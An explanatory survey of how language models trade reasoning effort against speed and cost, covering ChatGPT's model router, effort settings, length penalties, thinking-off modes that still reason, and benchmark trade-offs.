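OpenAI at first kept two models and automated the choice between them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), a fast model answered most questions and a reasoning model answered the harder ones. A router chose between them based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on which answers users preferred, when users switched models by hand, and how often answers were correct. The company already planned to combine the two models into one.

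Four months later, OpenAI removed the router for users on its free and cheapest plans. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a summary of reporting by Wired, says the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% but had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. Many preferred a quick answer to a better one. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* emphasises the savings instead, and both explanations may be right.

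Fast models remained the default in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model in May. A more recent OpenAI help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna as both the default for free users and the model behind their "Think" option, so free users no longer have separate fast and slow models.

### Effort settings

Many models now offer several levels of reasoning effort instead of an on/off switch. GPT-5.6, for example, comes in three sizes, each with five or six effort settings (Raschka, 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*).

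In *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) measured the effect of these settings by having four OpenAI models draw a pelican riding a bicycle in code. The table shows the output tokens for three of the models, from his *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison*.

| Effort | GPT-6 Astra | Cost of Astra's drawing | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
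|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not available | – | 1,731 | 1,176 |
| Low | 1,906 | 9.6 cents | 2,312 | 1,258 |
| Medium | 2,560 | 12.8 cents | 2,302 | 2,089 |
| High | 3,671 | 18.4 cents | 2,486 | 4,098 |
| Extra high | 6,766 | 33.9 cents | 9,776 | 7,072 |
| Maximum | 12,638 | 63.2 cents | 21,390 | 13,040 |

Astra generated 6.6 times as many tokens at maximum effort as at low effort. It has no "none" setting, so users cannot turn reasoning off completely.

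Terra produced about the same number of tokens at low, medium and high effort, then nearly four times as many at extra high. Each setting was tested with only one drawing, so some of this unevenness is probably chance. The counts also include the code for the picture, and a mathematics problem could produce a very different pattern. Because a drawing has no correct answer, the test cannot show whether the extra tokens make answers more accurate.

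### How one model learns several levels

One method is to charge the model for length during reinforcement learning. In a simple version, developers subtract a penalty for each token from the usual reward of 1 or 0. If an approach succeeds with probability p and takes L thousand tokens, its expected reward is

p − λL

where λ is the penalty per thousand tokens.

Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty of λ for every 1,000 tokens it uses. It can solve a problem 60% of the time with 2,000 tokens or 80% of the time with 10,000. If λ is 0.01, the long approach has the higher average reward, 0.70 compared with 0.58. If λ is 0.05, the short approach does, 0.50 compared with 0.30. A developer can state the effort level in the prompt and use a smaller penalty at higher levels, so that one model learns both approaches.

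The same reward encourages short answers to easy questions. If the two success rates were 95% and 97%, the short approach would earn 0.93 and the long one 0.87, even with the smaller penalty.

An alternative is to set a strict length limit. An answer that has not finished by the limit gets no reward, so the model learns to finish sooner. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) uses AIME 2024 to compare several methods for shortening the reasoning of DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, including ThinkPrune, which uses a length limit, and Efficient Reasoning, which uses a penalty.

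| Further training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 12,300 |
| ThinkPrune | 23.7 | 7,085 |
| Efficient Reasoning | 26.2 | 9,189 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.3 | 8,767 |

ThinkPrune cut the length by 42% and lost 1.4 points. But ordinary GRPO cut it by 29% and gained 3.2 points, so the special methods may account for only part of the reduction in length. R1-Zero's answers had grown longer under GRPO, but R1-Zero started from a base model, while this model already wrote very long chains of thought.

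In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on both reasoning and direct answers. Direct answers were shorter when the two kinds of example came from different questions, when the share of direct answers was somewhat higher, and when training on reasoning came first. With 20,000 examples, training on reasoning first reduced the average direct answer on MATH-500 from 2,214 tokens to 870.

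Developers can also set a reasoning budget from outside the model, as Muennighoff's team did with budget forcing. When Qwen3 reaches a limit set by the user, the software interrupts it with a sentence saying that time is short. The Qwen Team found that a model that had learned to answer both with full reasoning and with none could also answer from unfinished reasoning, without being trained specifically to do so.

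Forcing a model to skip its reasoning can make it less accurate than running it in its ordinary thinking-off mode. In *S1Arena-MM*, several models scored 2.0 to 6.4 points lower on images and video when the prompt asked for thinking and the software then supplied an empty thought.

### How the choice of effort goes wrong

A router has to judge how hard a question is before any model has tried to solve it, and a short, simple-looking problem may need a long solution. Its training signals can also conflict, since a router that learns from users who prefer fast answers may choose the fast model even when the slow one would be right more often. Usage limits can override the router too. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* reports that ChatGPT switched to the fast model when users had used up their allowance for heavier ones.

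A model that controls its own effort can fail to stop. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 kept reasoning on some prompts until they used up their available tokens, without ever answering. The testers had to impose a limit of 32,000 tokens. They suspect that the smallest models had too little reinforcement learning on their own answers, since larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably.

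*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model on 200 past AIME questions. The model failed to finish its reasoning on 87 of them, using an average of 10,000 tokens, and got only 11.5% of those right. Its overall accuracy was 59.5%, so it must have solved about 96% of the questions it did finish. The unfinished questions were probably harder, but a chain that keeps going is clearly a sign that the answer may be wrong.

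When total output is tightly limited, reasoning can use up the space for the answer. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on GSM8K. With a limit of 512 tokens, the model scored 98.3% with thinking off and 60.0% with it on. At 2,048 tokens the two modes tied, but thinking used about four times as many tokens.

### Reasoning with thinking switched off

Switching thinking off removes the separate reasoning section, but the model can still reason in its visible answer. Wang's team found that Qwen3-8B averaged 4,062 tokens per AIME 2024 problem with thinking off, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older chat model, averaged 1,729. Qwen3-8B also used words such as "wait" and "hmm", which the older model never used.

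The team had another model, gpt-oss-20b, read answers that Qwen3 models had written with thinking off, and it found reasoning in 92% to 100% of them. This is weaker evidence than the extra length and the backtracking, because the definition of reasoning covered any chain of thought in the answer, and ordinary chat models also show their working. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) likewise calls the thinking-off mode of released hybrid models "a softened form of thinking".

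Models released purely as chat models do this too. Marie reports that several recent ones write thousands of tokens on AIME problems, including self-questioning and abandoned attempts. One of them, Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507, scored nearly 30 points higher on the AIME than the first Qwen3 version did with thinking off.

Further training of the thinking-off mode can increase the effect. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) trained three small models only in that mode. They then tested the models on 120 contest problems to see whether they had become better at answering directly or had started to respond as they do in thinking mode.

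To find out, they recorded each original model's internal activity with thinking on and with it off. The average difference between the two gave them a direction in that activity that corresponds to thinking. Pushing the original model along this direction, with thinking off and no training, reproduced 92% to 110% of the best trained version's accuracy gain.

They then reversed the shift that training had caused and calculated how much of the gain disappeared:

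share of gain removed = (A_trained − A_reversed) / (A_trained − A_original)

where A is accuracy with thinking off. If training raised accuracy from 20% to 40% and the reversal lowered it to 29%, the share would be 55%. Across nine trained models, it ranged from 42% to 79%. Pushing the models in a random direction made almost no difference, so the loss was not simply damage from the interference.

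*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. A higher score with thinking off may mean only that the model can more easily access reasoning it could already do with thinking on.

### What this does to comparisons

If the chat mode also reasons, comparing it with the thinking mode understates what reasoning adds. Wang's team showed this by training the same 7-billion-parameter base model in three ways.

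| Training examples | Thinking | MATH-500 | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | – | 53.1 | 430 | 2.3 | 583 |
| Both kinds | Off | 77.4 | 2,971 | 5.0 | 854 |
| Both kinds | On | 86.1 | 4,539 | 29.3 | 12,615 |
| Reasoning only | On | 86.7 | 4,341 | 33.3 | 12,325 |

With thinking on, the hybrid model scored 8.7 points higher on MATH-500 than with thinking off, and 33.0 points higher than the model trained on direct answers. On the AIME, where the hybrid wrote short answers with thinking off, the gains over the two baselines were much closer, at 24.3 and 27.0 points.

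Hidden reasoning may explain only part of the hybrid's 24-point lead over the direct-answer model on MATH-500. The hybrid may also have learned some mathematics from the reasoning examples, written by DeepSeek-R1, that it could use in either mode. But its answers were also seven times as long as the direct-answer model's.

The choice of baseline also changes how many more tokens thinking appears to use. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 63.3% with thinking on and 24.0% with it off, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 6.7%. Thinking added 39 points for 2.8 times the tokens compared with Qwen3-8B's non-thinking mode, and 57 points for 6.6 times the tokens compared with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each additional correct answer took about 18,600 tokens against the first baseline and 17,100 against the second. These figures are close because the gain and the increase in tokens were both smaller against the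 first baseline. However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also has a weaker base model.

An overly strict baseline has the opposite effect. *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) tested models that had to answer without writing any steps first. Under this restriction, Qwen3.5-27B scored 46.7% on GSM8K and 8.4% on a set of HMMT February problems. Qwen3-32B, an older model of similar size, scored 98.3% on a sample of GSM8K with thinking off but with room to write a short solution. A comparison with the strict baseline measures the value of all written working, including the few lines that chat models have always produced.

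Performance without written reasoning is also improving. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra, working this way, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human roughly 15 to 40 minutes.

Marie recommends reporting the token count next to every accuracy score, because the name of the mode no longer shows whether a "chat" result came from 500 tokens or 5,000.

### Why developers kept a fast mode

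Early reasoning models were worse at some other tasks, which gave developers a third reason, besides delay and cost, to keep a fast mode. For example, the Qwen Team lists R1 at 83.3% and V3 at 86.1% on IFEval, a test of instruction following.

In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses in models that had learned to reason by imitating stronger ones.

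| Original chat model | IFEval | After reasoning training | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.8 | OpenThinker-7B | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 77.3 | OpenThinker-32B | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 77.3 | s1.1-32B | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 89.8 | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 76.9 |

The models tended to focus on the content of a request and miss its format requirements. For example, R1-Distill-Llama-70B planned its answer correctly but added "the" to a closing phrase it had to reproduce exactly. Safety also declined, with the share of harmful requests that s1.1-32B refused falling from 95% to 49%.

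These losses seem to come mainly from narrow training, because later models largely avoided them. Qwen3-32B scored 73.0% on IFEval after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. After Alibaba also trained it to answer directly and gave it more general training, it scored 85.0% with thinking on and 83.2% with it off. All eight Qwen3 models did better on IFEval with thinking on, by 0.2 to 4.7 points. Anthropic also said that extended thinking improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's instruction following. Not all early reasoning models showed the loss, since o1 scored 92.6% on IFEval, compared with 86.5% for GPT-4o.

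Thinking still lowered Qwen3's scores on some tasks. On creative writing with a required length, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 with thinking on and 87.3 with it off. On RULER, a test of how well models use very long documents, all six Qwen3 models tested scored 1.7 to 5.0 points lower with thinking on.
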